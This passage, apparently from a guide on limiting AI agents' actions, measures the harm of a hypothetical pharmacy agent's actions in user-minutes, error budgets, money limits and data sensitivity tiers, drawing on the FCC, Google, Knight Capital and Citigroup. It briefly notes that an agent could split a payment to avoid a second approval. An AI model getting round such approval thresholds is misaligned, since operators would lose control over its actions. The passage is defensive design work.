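The share of customers affected doesn't show how long an outage lasts. Multiplying the number of people without service by the length of the outage accounts for both. The result is in user-minutes, where one user-minute is one user without service for one minute. If the number of users without service changes during an outage of $T$ minutes, an engineer adds up the number $n_t$ for each minute:

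$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t$$

For example, if 1,000 users lose service for ten minutes and half of them remain without it for another ten, the outage is 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 user-minutes.

### The American rule on telephone outages

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has used user-minutes since 2004 to decide which telecommunications outages companies must report. Its earlier rule covered outages that lasted at least 30 minutes and potentially affected at least 30,000 customers. The FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004) extended the duty to mobile and satellite companies and multiplied the two old numbers to get one metric for every type of network: 30 minutes × 30,000 users = 900,000 user-minutes. Companies must report an outage that reaches this total and lasts at least 30 minutes.

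Multiplying users by minutes made more outages reportable. An outage that cuts off 10,000 people for 90 minutes now counts, although it would have fallen well short of the old threshold of 30,000 customers. But an outage in a small town with 1,000 telephones would have to last 15 hours to reach the total. Staff at the Kansas utility regulator wanted a threshold of 150,000 user-minutes to capture rural outages, which the same town would reach in two and a half hours. The FCC refused, even though it noted that telephone service is particularly vital in rural areas because emergency help is harder to reach.

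The FCC counts everyone an outage potentially affects, including people who are asleep. Some companies asked to count blocked calls instead. The FCC replied that blocked calls measure actual impact, but that it wanted to find weak points in the network that could affect many people at another time of day. An operator deciding whether an agent may change something at 3 a.m. can count only the people likely to be using the service then. But if the agent may make the change at any hour, the operator should count the users at the busiest hour.

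The Code of Federal Regulations' *Outage reporting requirements* still applies the limit of 900,000 user-minutes to cable, landline, mobile, satellite and internet telephony, in each case with the 30-minute minimum. Companies must also report some outages regardless of user-minutes, such as the failure of a mobile switching centre for 30 minutes, and operators of certain large exchanges use a limit of 90,000 blocked calls instead. A 2026 FCC order, *Resilient Networks*, simplifies reporting during disasters by excusing companies from ordinary outage reports if they file daily disaster reports.

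Outages that may affect the facilities behind 911, the emergency number, or 988, the suicide and crisis line, have separate triggers. According to the definitions reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw, a 911 outage can qualify in four ways, three of which require 900,000 user-minutes. Losing callers' location data is one of those three, although the FCC wrote in 2004 that this loss had made the difference between life and death. The fourth is a router losing its ability to process 911 calls for 30 minutes, regardless of how many people it serves. Companies must also warn the affected emergency centres, and the FCC's *Disruptions to Communications; Improving 911 Reliability* (2023) sets a deadline of 30 minutes after discovery so that a centre can tell the public about other ways to get help.

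### How an error budget works

Companies that run online services usually express the failure they will accept as a share. A service level objective (SLO) is the share of requests or time for which a service is meant to work, and the error budget is the rest:

$$\text{error budget} = 1 - \text{SLO}$$

Engineers set the SLO below 100% on purpose. Google's *Implementing SLOs* argues that a team with a target of 100% could never update its service, because changes are the main source of outages.

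*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model policy for an invented game service at Google. If the service receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, an SLO of 99.9% allows 1,000 errors. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget (200 errors here), the team must conduct a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong, and commit to at least one top-priority fix. If the service exceeds its budget, the team stops all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its SLO again.

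An error budget puts failures with different causes on one scale. Google works through an example with an SLO of 97%, which allows 109,897 errors in four weeks. A faulty release that causes 14,066 errors before engineers withdraw it uses 13% of the budget. A failed database server that takes 20 hours to restore causes about 72,000 errors and uses 65%. The server failure is five times as large, but it happens once every five years, while the company has two or three faulty releases a year. Averaged over a year, faulty releases use at least twice as much of the budget. That comparison is useful for deciding what to fix, but a threshold for a single action should use only the share of the budget that one failure uses, such as the 13% or the 65%, because blast radius doesn't include how often failures happen.

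These examples count requests, but a company can also state its budget in user-minutes, which Google lists among the possible measures.

### The pharmacy's outages

Suppose the pharmacy has an SLO of 99.9% over four weeks, or 40,320 minutes. For its 30,000 active customers, the error budget is

$$30{,}000 \times 40{,}320 \times 0.001 = 1{,}209{,}600 \text{ user-minutes}$$

| Rank | Action | User-minutes lost | Share of four-week budget |
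|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete a storage volume (action 5) | 30,000 × 360 = 10,800,000 | 893% |
| 2 | Change a payment setting (action 2) | 30,000 × 20 = 600,000 | 50% |
| 3, tied | Purge expired logs (action 1) | 0 | 0% |
| 3, tied | Export prescription records (action 3) | 0 | 0% |
| 3, tied | Issue wrong refunds (action 4) | 0 | 0% |

Measured in user-minutes, the volume deletion alone ranks first, unlike in the earlier units, and is 18 times as large as the payment change. It uses about nine error budgets, but the payment change would still require a postmortem under Thurgood's 20% rule.

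Whom the operator counts matters as much here as it did for the share of customers. The choice cancels out if the operator uses the same population for the outage and the budget, and the outage affects all of it. If the pharmacy counts all 2,000,000 customers, the payment change uses 40,000,000 user-minutes instead of 600,000, but the budget also grows, from 1,209,600 to 80,640,000. The change uses 50% of the budget either way. Comparing the 40,000,000 user-minutes with the smaller budget would wrongly give 33 budgets.

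The choice of whom to count does not cancel out when the limit is a fixed number of user-minutes. Under a limit of 900,000 user-minutes, the payment change would pass if the pharmacy counts only active customers, but would exceed the limit 44 times over if it counts everyone.

Counting active customers also makes the result depend on the time of day. If 60,000 people use the pharmacy in the evening and 3,000 at 3 a.m., a 20-minute outage uses 99% of the budget in the evening and 5% at night. An operator could reasonably let an agent make a change at 3 a.m. but not in the evening.

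### Measuring downtime user by user

The pharmacy's arithmetic assumes that the service works for everyone or for nobody, which is rarely true of large services. Google's contract for its office software, then called G Suite, counted the service as down if more than 5% of users' requests failed, so an error rate of 5.1% counted the same as one of 99%. Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues avoided such a cut-off in *Meaningful Availability* (2020) by calculating separately for each user when the service was up.

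They treat every request a user makes as a test of the service. If the request succeeds, they count the time until the user's next request as uptime. If it fails, they count that time as downtime. If the next request comes only after a long gap, they treat the user as inactive and count neither. For Gmail the limit is 30 minutes, because 99% of the gaps between a user's requests are shorter than that. They then add up the results for all users:

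$$\text{user-uptime} = \frac{\sum_u \text{uptime}(u)}{\sum_u \left(\text{uptime}(u) + \text{downtime}(u)\right)}$$

One minus this ratio is the share of user-minutes lost, so a company can compare it directly with its error budget.

The usual alternative to user-uptime is the success ratio, the number of successful requests divided by all requests. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a user's request succeeds at 12:00, the next fails at 12:01, and a third succeeds at 12:04. The success ratio is 67% because two of the three requests succeeded, but user-uptime is 25% because the service was up for only one of the four minutes. Mukherji uses an example with the same two percentages in *User Uptime in Practice* to explain why Pinterest adopted user-uptime.

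Very active users distort the success ratio. In one large group of Google users, 1% of the users made 62% of the requests, so the ratio mostly described that 1%. Hauer and colleagues also investigated why a customer organisation with more than 100,000 users had an unusually poor success ratio in Gmail. A few people there had installed a program that copied their mailboxes, but it failed on large ones and kept retrying. Those people could still read their email, but the failed retries lowered the success ratio for the whole organisation, a bias that user-uptime didn't have.

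Hauer and colleagues also tested success ratio and user-uptime on simulated data. They gave 10,000 simulated users a 15-minute outage within an hour, so the true availability was 75%. Both measures averaged about 75%, but user-uptime varied much less from run to run. When the simulated users retried their failed requests, the success ratio fell below the true value, while user-uptime stayed close to it. The simulation is better evidence than Google's own traffic, because nobody knows the true availability for that traffic and the company rescaled the published availability curves to keep the real figures secret.

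User-uptime still depends on someone deciding what counts as a failure. Mukherji calls this difficult, and Pinterest corrects some of its results by hand. She also reports that failures in the app or browser make up most of the downtime, so a company that checks only its servers' logs could miss most of it.

The 30-minute limit can make long outages look smaller than they are. If a customer's order fails at 10:00 and they don't try again until 15:00, the gap exceeds the limit, so those five hours add nothing to the downtime. Hauer and colleagues found that longer limits made little difference to their results, but email programs check for messages automatically, while someone who can't buy medicine may well stop trying. After a six-hour outage, the pharmacy might count far fewer than 10,800,000 lost user-minutes from its logs. An operator forecasting the outage should therefore use the number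 of customers normally active at that hour, as the table does.

### When harm is not proportional to user-minutes

Adding up user-minutes assumes that harm doubles when an outage affects twice as many people or lasts twice as long. One person without service for a 30-day month loses 43,200 user-minutes, the same total as 43,200 people who lose service for one minute each. Most of those 43,200 people would reload the page and forget about it, while the person without service for a month might be unable to renew a prescription.

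A total also doesn't show how the loss is spread among users. The pharmacy could permanently lock out 2,000 people, 0.1% of its customers, and still just meet a 99.9% SLO if those people were about as active as everyone else. Google suggests tracking the number of customers who individually receive the promised level of service. But most pharmacy customers make few requests, and Google warns that the measure is noisy for such customers because a single failure can put one of them below the SLO.

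The length of each interruption also matters. Hauer and colleagues compare ten seconds of poor service at the start of every hour with six hours of poor service at a busy time once a quarter. Over 90 days, both add up to six hours. The short interruptions are a minor nuisance because a second attempt works, but people lose most of a working day to the long one.

To tell such cases apart, Hauer and colleagues look for the worst period of each length, from one minute up to a month or quarter. For periods of length $w$, they calculate

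$$\text{MCR}(w) = \min_{t_2 - t_1 = w} A(t_1, t_2)$$

where $A(t_1, t_2)$ is the user-uptime between $t_1$ and $t_2$, and MCR stands for minimal cumulative ratio. In one month, Google's file storage service Drive and its messaging service Hangouts had the same overall availability. The calculation showed that a single episode of about four hours accounted for much of the loss at Hangouts, while Drive had many short interruptions.

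Some outages become dangerous only after a certain time. Suppose some of the pharmacy's customers order when they have one day's medicine left. Eight six-hour outages spread over a year would delay their orders, but a single 48-hour outage would leave some of them without medicine. If equally many customers are active throughout, the totals are equal. In general, if $d_u$ is how long user $u$ goes without service and $h(d)$ is the harm done by an interruption of length $d$, the total harm is

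$$H = \sum_u h(d_u)$$

User-minutes measure this correctly only if $h(d)$ is proportional to $d$. For these customers, $h$ stays low for about a day and then rises steeply, whereas for someone calling an ambulance it rises steeply within minutes.

An operator can partly solve this problem by setting a maximum duration as well as a limit on user-minutes. The FCC instead uses a minimum duration, so an outage that cuts off a million people for 29 minutes doesn't meet its general criteria, even though it adds up to 29,000,000 user-minutes. A minimum may keep brief faults out of the regulator's files, but a threshold for an agent's actions shouldn't include one, because the pharmacy's payment change would then never count.

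### Harm without an outage

The prescription export and the wrong refunds both score zero user-minutes, the same as the log purge, because the pharmacy's website keeps working. Even the lowest limit on user-minutes would not stop the export or the refunds.

Reliability engineers have measures for some failures of this kind. Google recommends tracking correctness, the share of records that come out with the right value, and durability, the share of stored records that a company can still read. A correctness measure would detect the wrong refunds. The agent usually issues 40 refunds a day, or 1,120 in four weeks, so adding 3,000 wrong ones would make 73% of the total incorrect. The measure doesn't account for the amount refunded, so the result would still be 73% if each refund were €4,000 instead of €40.

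The export would not change either measure, because the pharmacy still has every record and every record is still correct. The patients have lost confidentiality, which neither correctness nor durability covers.

Durability also matters for the volume deletion, because user-minutes stop accumulating once the service is running again, even if it is running on old data, as PocketOS's software was after the deletion. Counting readable records can also mislead. Google gives the example of a service with a billion records spanning ten years, whose user wants only today's. If today's records are missing, almost all the data are still readable, but the user has none of the records they want.

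### A share of the remaining budget as a limit

For actions that might cause an outage, an operator could let an agent risk a fixed share of whatever error budget is left. If $n$ users would lose service for $d$ minutes, $R$ is the remaining budget and $f$ is the share, the agent may act alone if

$$n\,d \le f R$$

With $f$ = 10% and a full budget, the pharmacy's limit is 120,960 user-minutes, or about four minutes without service for all 30,000 active customers. The payment change, at 600,000 user-minutes, exceeds this limit and would need a person's approval.

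The agent could also make the change safer. If it applied the new setting to 5% of customers first, a 20-minute failure would amount to 30,000 user-minutes and the change could go ahead. It could also go ahead if the pharmacy's systems restored the old setting automatically after three minutes, which would reduce the total to 90,000. Both precautions help the change meet a limit in user-minutes, but only the first would help it meet a limit on the share of customers affected.

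A limit set as a fixed share of the remaining budget also shrinks after each failure. Ten mistakes in a row, each as large as the rule allows, would leave $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the budget. With a constant limit of 120,960 user-minutes, ten mistakes at the limit would use up all of it. The company also doesn't have to invent a number for the agent. Google expects product managers, developers and reliability engineers to agree on an SLO before anyone enforces it, so the budget already reflects how much failure they will accept.

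The rule depends on a forecast of $d$, which includes the time taken to notice the failure. Noticing the failure can take much longer than repairing it. An operator without automatic detection should use the time that past incidents took, which will exceed four minutes for many changes.

If the agent starts 20 changes at once and each could use 10% of the budget, together they could use twice the budget. The system therefore has to reserve each change's forecast share of the budget when the change starts, and release it once the change has proved harmless. If two failures cut off the same customers at the same time, the system would count the lost user-minutes twice, but overestimating the loss is safer than underestimating it.

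The limit also tightens when the agent is not to blame. If an outage at the pharmacy's hosting company used up the budget, $R$ would be zero and the agent could do nothing that risked an outage, including repairs. Thurgood likewise stops releases when the budget is exceeded, whatever the cause, but exempts urgent repairs. An agent would need a similar exemption. For a repair made while the service is down, the operator could count only the user-minutes that a failed repair would add.

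Finally, the operator has to choose how the budget refills. Google recommends a rolling four-week window, since users don't forget a bad outage when a new month begins. But the agent's limit jumps when an old outage drops out of the window. After the payment failure, the pharmacy's limit would be 60,960 user-minutes. Four weeks later it would double overnight, although nobody had made the agent safer. The pharmacy could instead restore the lost part gradually, or keep the lower limit until someone fixes the cause.

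## Money limits and second approvals in payments and trading

The pharmacy's wrong refunds score zero user-minutes, but they cost the company €120,000. Banks and brokers decide which payments and trades can go ahead based on the amount of money at stake, which they often call the "monetary exposure". That term can mean four different things.

### Four amounts for one batch of refunds

The notional amount is the face value of a payment or trade. For 3,000 refunds of €40, it is €120,000. Software can read this amount from the instruction before any money moves.

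The worst possible loss is the most the company could lose if the action is wrong. For the refunds, it is slightly more than the notional amount, because the pharmacy might spend money trying to recover them and fail. If contacting each customer costs €5, the pharmacy could lose €135,000. In trading, the worst possible loss can exceed the notional amount by much more. Someone who buys €1,000,000 of shares can lose little more than that, but someone who sells borrowed shares (a short sale) must later buy them back, and there is no upper limit on the price.

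The loss after recovery is what remains once some of the money has come back. If $N$ is the notional amount, $\rho$ is the share recovered and $c$ is the cost of recovering it, then

$$L = N(1 - \rho) + c$$

If 70% of the customers repay, the pharmacy loses €36,000 in refunds and €15,000 in costs, a total of €51,000. It can't know this figure in advance, only that the loss will be between €15,000, if everyone repays, and €135,000, if nobody does.

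The expected loss is the loss multiplied by the probability that the action is wrong. If one batch in 500 is wrong, the expected loss on a batch of this size is €51,000 / 500 = €102.

| Meaning of exposure | Refund batch | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Notional amount | €120,000 | The payment instruction |
| Worst possible loss | €135,000 | The cost of trying to recover the money |
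| Loss after recovery | €51,000 | How many customers will repay |
| Expected loss | €102 | How many will repay, and how often the agent is wrong |

Expected loss is useful for buying insurance or setting money aside, but it doesn't measure blast radius because it includes the chance of a mistake. It also makes a fragile threshold, because the result depends on the error rate. A €1,000 limit on expected loss would let the batch through if one batch in 500 were wrong, but would stop it if one in 50 were wrong, since the expected loss would then be €1,020.

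For ordinary payments, the notional amount is the best basis for a threshold because the operator knows it exactly and it is close to the worst possible loss.

### Limits on single payments and running totals

A transaction limit caps each payment and can catch a typing error that turns €40 into €4,000. To stop 3,000 wrong payments of €40, the pharmacy needs a running-total limit, which caps the sum over a period. With a limit of $K$, the system allows a new payment $x$ only if

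$$x + S + O \le K$$

where $S$ is the amount already paid in the period and $O$ is the amount the agent has ordered but the bank has not yet paid. If the system ignored $O$, the agent could order all 3,000 refunds before the first one counted.

The pharmacy's usual 40 refunds a day come to €1,600. With a daily limit of €5,000, the agent could pay at most 125 of the wrong refunds in a day. A mistake that stayed within that limit could still cost €120,000 over 24 days, so the pharmacy might want a monthly limit too. If the total reset at midnight, the agent could pay €5,000 just before midnight and another €5,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this. The total also has to cover everyone who can spend the same money, since ten agents with separate limits of €5,000 could spend €50,000 a day.

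If a payment exceeds the limit, a hard block stops it, and the person entering it can't override the block. A soft block displays a warning that the person can dismiss. Under dual authorization, a second person has to approve the payment before it takes effect. Companies often require a second approval only above a set amount, so an agent could avoid it by splitting a large payment into small ones. The threshold should therefore also apply to the running total of payments.

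### What US brokers must check before sending an order

Brokers' computers send orders to stock exchanges much faster than people can review them. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to markets to check orders before sending them. The rule applies whether brokers trade for customers or with their own capital.

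The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to enforce a running-total limit by preventing orders that exceed "pre-set credit or capital thresholds in the aggregate" for each customer and for the broker itself. Where appropriate, the broker must also set narrower limits, such as one for a single sector or security.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a second set of checks, meant to catch errors. The broker must block orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The SEC's explanation of the rule adds checks that don't concern amounts. For example, the broker must block trades in securities that it or its customer is not allowed to trade, and let only authorized people use its trading systems. It must also keep direct and exclusive control over the checks.

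The rule lets each broker choose its thresholds, but regulators can object to unreasonable ones. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, lists unreasonable daily limits for customers among the faults FINRA has found. FINRA also expects firms to give reasons for changing a limit and to restore the old one after a temporary change.

### Knight Capital's 4 million trades

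On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC, the trouble began when a technician forgot to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still had code for a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had switched that feature on, so orders that reached that server started the old code.

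The old code was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares already traded and never retested the code. So the server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on them, about 7% of their combined value.

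The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have let them all through. A limit on the running total would have caught the error almost immediately. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. The positions ended up more than 3,000 times as large as that limit, and if they grew at an even pace, they passed it within the first second. Some of Knight's trading groups also had limits, but these did not count outstanding orders, the $O$ in the formula above.

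Nobody could have approved the trades one at a time, because there were about 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they had to know the limits themselves, and their monitoring screen produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, and those servers started running the old code as well.

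A second approval would have been useful earlier, when the technician installed the software. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and averted the losses. Copying software to a server, the action that needed the check, has no notional amount.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first it had brought under the market access rule.

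### Citigroup's Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent out $894 million in a transaction that three people had approved. Citibank was the agent for the lenders on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In Re* (2022) recounts that Citibank intended to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest and move the $894 million principal to an internal account.

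The bank's software sent money to outside accounts by default. To keep the principal inside the bank, an employee had to enter the internal account in three fields. The employee who prepared the transaction filled in only one, believing that was enough. The colleague who checked it and the senior manager who gave final approval believed the same. The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without stating the amount. The colleague clicked "yes" because he expected the interest to leave.

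Requiring three approvals helps most when the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss only 0.1%. But if all three misunderstand the form in the same way in 2% of cases, they miss about 2.1%. A fourth approver with the same misunderstanding would not have helped Citibank. The same problem could arise if a company has one AI agent approve payments made by another agent running on the same model.

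The software could have caught the error, even if no one understood the form, by checking whether much more money was going out than Revlon had sent Citibank for the interest. The SEC similarly criticized Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it.

The payment also shows how hard it is to predict the loss after recovery. Citibank found the error the next morning and asked for the principal back. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million, or 43%. Ten other managers, representing 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong motive to keep it, since Revlon seemed deeply insolvent and the loan was trading at 20–30% of its face value.

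New York law generally requires people to return mistaken payments, with an exception for some creditors who receive what a borrower owes them. In 2021 a trial court applied the exception and let the managers keep the money Citibank had sent them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit vacated that judgment in September 2022 because the managers had notice of the mistake and the loan was not due for another three years. Citibank therefore went two years without knowing whether it would lose around $500 million or far less. An operator who sets a limit on an agent's payments should not count on getting any of the money back.

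### Citigroup's mistaken basket trade

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker intended to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the amount of money. Each unit was worth about $7,700. The trader checked the value in another field, but the software had no price data and used a price of −1, so it displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader.

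The order covered 349 stocks, and several controls stopped parts of it:

| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order entered | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Orders the trading system did not accept | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Orders the trading system suspended after they had begun to trade | $163 billion | about $25 billion |

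Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. It lost $48 million.

The hard blocks stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares in a single stock. The orders averaged about $1.3 billion per stock, so 291 of the 349 passed. The London desk had no hard block on the total, so, as with the pharmacy's refunds, the limits on individual orders did not limit their sum. Citigroup's New York desk had had a block on the total since 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the whole basket.

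The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of large UK financial firms, counts 711 alerts in the trader's warning window, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss all the soft warnings at once. The system had a soft limit of $100 million on the basket's total, but its warning showed no amount because the price data were missing.

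After dismissing the warnings, the trader reached a final confirmation box that did show the total, about $196 billion, and clicked "OK". The amount was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. A clear figure might have saved Citibank in the Revlon case, but it didn't stop this trader. The confirmation also came from the person who had made the mistake, so it didn't count as a second approval.

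Two monitoring teams also failed to catch the error in time. One was covering for colleagues on leave and failed to act on 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team didn't raise the problem until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the trade. The trader noticed the error first, after seeing a rapidly growing short position of $800 million where there should have been a long one.

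Citigroup then added a $4 billion hard block in London and lowered the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total. The $4 billion block would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it is still 69 times the size of the intended trade, so it would not stop a trader who entered $580 million instead of $58 million.

### Face value compared with loss

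The notional amount of a trade can be a poor guide to the loss. The basket the London trader entered was about 67 times as large as Knight's final positions, yet Knight lost almost ten times as much as Citigroup. Citigroup's software divided the orders into small parts to sell over the whole day, and the trader cancelled them after about 14 minutes. If the software had sold faster or the trader had noticed later, Citigroup could have lost much more.

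The notional amount is still the better basis for a hard block because it was available before the trade began, when nobody could have known how long the trader would take to notice the error. But an operator should treat it as a limit on how much the agent can trade, not as a forecast of what a mistake would cost.

### Spending limits for agents that pay

Several payment systems for AI agents appeared in 2025, and they differ in what they cap and who authorizes it. In the first version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, the buyer confirms a purchase and the agent's platform gets a payment token for it. The token works once, with one merchant, and has a maximum amount and an expiry time.

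Google's Agent Payments Protocol relies on signed permissions called mandates. If the user is present, they sign a mandate for specific goods at a specific price. Otherwise, they sign one in advance that describes what the agent may buy, and they can include a price limit and an expiry time. Visa's Intelligent Commerce also lets cardholders set spending limits and conditions for an agent.

x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets software pay websites for individual requests. The agent's wallet can sign each payment without a person seeing it. The agent can spend only what is in the wallet, so an operator can cap its spending by putting a small amount there.

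An agent that obtains 100 tokens worth up to €50 each can spend €5,000, so its operator needs a limit on the running total as well as on each token. A signature proves only that someone agreed to the payment, not that the payment was correct, and all three reviewers of the Revlon transaction would presumably have signed it.

These systems are mainly designed for agents that buy things. The pharmacy's agent issues refunds for the seller, so a limit on a shopper's token or mandate would not stop the batch of 3,000. The pharmacy would have to set its limit with its bank or payment company, or in its own software.

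### What money limits miss

Money limits don't stop harmful actions that have no price. The refund batch is the pharmacy's largest action by amount paid out, at €120,000, and the other four score zero. The company would lose sales during the six-hour outage and might owe compensation to the patients whose records it exposed, but neither amount appears in the agent's instruction. The pharmacy could estimate a price for these harms, but the limit would then depend on that estimate.

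An agent can also lose money without making a payment. If it changed the price of a €40 medicine to €4, the pharmacy would lose €36 on every sale while still taking money in. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in a somewhat similar way in October 2011, when one of its desks kept quoting prices based on test data after a weekend exercise.

A firm's loss figure can also leave out other people's losses. During Knight's 45 minutes, its trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices as a result and some got better ones, but Knight's $460 million loss includes none of this. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of Citigroup's basket trade, though the FCA says only that the sales coincided with the fall. When it announced Citigroup's fine, the FCA (2024) said that the firm's failings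 had "risked creating a disorderly market".

The SEC says in its guidance that the market access rule should also protect other traders and the stability of the financial system. But the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes the financial controls as limiting the broker's exposure. A broker with plenty of capital could set a high threshold and harm other traders long before reaching it.

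If the pharmacy's agent overcharged 3,000 customers by €40 each, the customers would lose €120,000 and the pharmacy's bank balance would rise by the same amount. A limit on the pharmacy's outgoing payments would not stop any of those charges.

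## Data sensitivity tiers and weighted records

None of the units so far reflects how sensitive the 400 records in the pharmacy's prescription export are. Organisations that hold confidential data usually sort it into sensitivity tiers by how much harm would result from disclosing, altering or losing it. Some also give each record a numerical weight so that they can score a whole table.

### Three ratings under FIPS 199

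US federal agencies classify their information under FIPS 199, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Private companies may use it too. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004) sets out the scheme, and NIST's website still listed that edition in January 2026.

An agency gives each type of information three ratings:

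- Confidentiality: how much harm would follow if someone disclosed the information without permission?
- Integrity: how much harm would follow if someone altered or destroyed it?
- Availability: how much harm would follow if people could not get at it when they needed it?

Each rating is low, moderate or high. NIST defines low as a "limited" adverse effect on the organisation's operations, its assets or individuals, moderate as a serious effect, and high as a severe or catastrophic one. The ratings describe what would happen if the event occurred, regardless of its likelihood, so they fit the definition of blast radius.

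A system that holds several types of information takes the highest rating among them for each of the three objectives. The highest of those three ratings becomes the system's overall level, a rule called the high watermark. According to the vendor Knox Systems, a single high rating makes the whole system high-impact, and the ratings determine which security controls the system needs.

### Reading a price list and changing it

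An operator at the pharmacy might rate some of its data like this:

| Data | If disclosed | If altered | If unavailable | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public price list | No harm | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Prescription records | High | High | Moderate | High |
| Expired logs | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Anyone may read the price list, but a wrong price can cost the pharmacy money on every sale. If the operator requires approval for every action on moderate data, the highest-value rule means the agent can't even look up a price without approval. The rule also makes the nightly log purge a high-impact action if the logs are on the same system as the prescriptions.

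Using the highest of the confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings makes sense when an organisation decides how well to protect a system, because an intruder might do anything there. It also makes sense when deciding which systems an agent may access. But when an agent proposes a specific action, the operator knows what the action is and can use the rating that fits it. The confidentiality rating applies to sending data out, and the integrity rating applies to changing data. Both the integrity and availability ratings apply to deletion, because destroying information also counts as a loss of integrity, according to Clayton State University's guide to the standard.

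Privacy specialists divide harms in much the same way. *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets* (2025) lists three "feared events" for personal data: illegitimate access, unwanted modification and disappearance. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, notes that disclosing someone's medical details may have different consequences from losing them. A patient might face embarrassment or discrimination if their prescriptions leak, but might get the wrong medicine if the records disappear.

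### What makes personal data sensitive

NIST has a separate guide for personal data, meaning information that someone can link to an individual. McCallister, Grance and Scarfone (2010), in *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, again use low, moderate and high, but for confidentiality alone. They suggest six factors for choosing the level, which describe rather different things:

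| Factor | What the organisation considers | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | How easily someone could link the data to a person | Harm to each person |
| Quantity | How many people someone could identify | Reach |
| Field sensitivity | How sensitive the fields are, alone and together | Harm to each person |
| Context of use | Why the organisation holds the data | Harm to each person |
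| Legal obligations | Which laws protect the data | Mostly harm to the organisation |
| Access and location | How many people and systems use the data, and whether they leave the site | Likelihood of a breach |

Access and location should not count towards blast radius. Data that many employees use every day is easier to steal, but stealing it does no more harm to the people it describes.

A large number of records can raise the sensitivity level, but a small number should never lower it. A breach of 25 million records may be worse than one of 25, but an HIV diagnosis is no less sensitive when only one person's record leaks. To show why context matters, McCallister and colleagues compare two lists of names, addresses and phone numbers, one of subscribers to a general newsletter and the other of undercover police officers. Software that rates data by field names alone would put both lists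 in the same tier.

NIST's website still listed the 2010 edition by McCallister and colleagues in June 2026.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no numbered tiers, but it gives extra protection to special categories of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says in its breach guidelines that organisations should consider damage likely when a breach involves sensitive data such as health information or criminal convictions. The pharmacy's prescriptions are health data, so the export falls in the stricter class however few people it affects.

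A list of categories is easy to apply, but it can give the wrong sensitivity for particular records. For example, the special categories include a well-known politician's political affiliation, which is already public, but not bank card numbers, which a thief can use immediately.

### ENISA's severity formula

ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013) tries to account for such differences with a formula. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, and it developed the method with experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities. The severity of a breach is

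$$SE = DPC \times EI + CB$$

The data processing context (*DPC*) is scored from 1 to 4. Simple data such as contact details start at 1, behavioural data at 2, financial data at 3 and sensitive data such as health at 4. The assessor then adjusts the score for context. A list of names and phone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a supermarket and 3 if it comes from an online pharmacy for people with diabetes. Full credit card details score 4, but details of cards that expired years ago score 1. If the data belong to several categories, the assessor uses the highest score.

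*EI*, the ease of identification, can be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A full name that is common in a country scores 0.25, but it scores 1 when the breach also includes the person's date of birth and email address.

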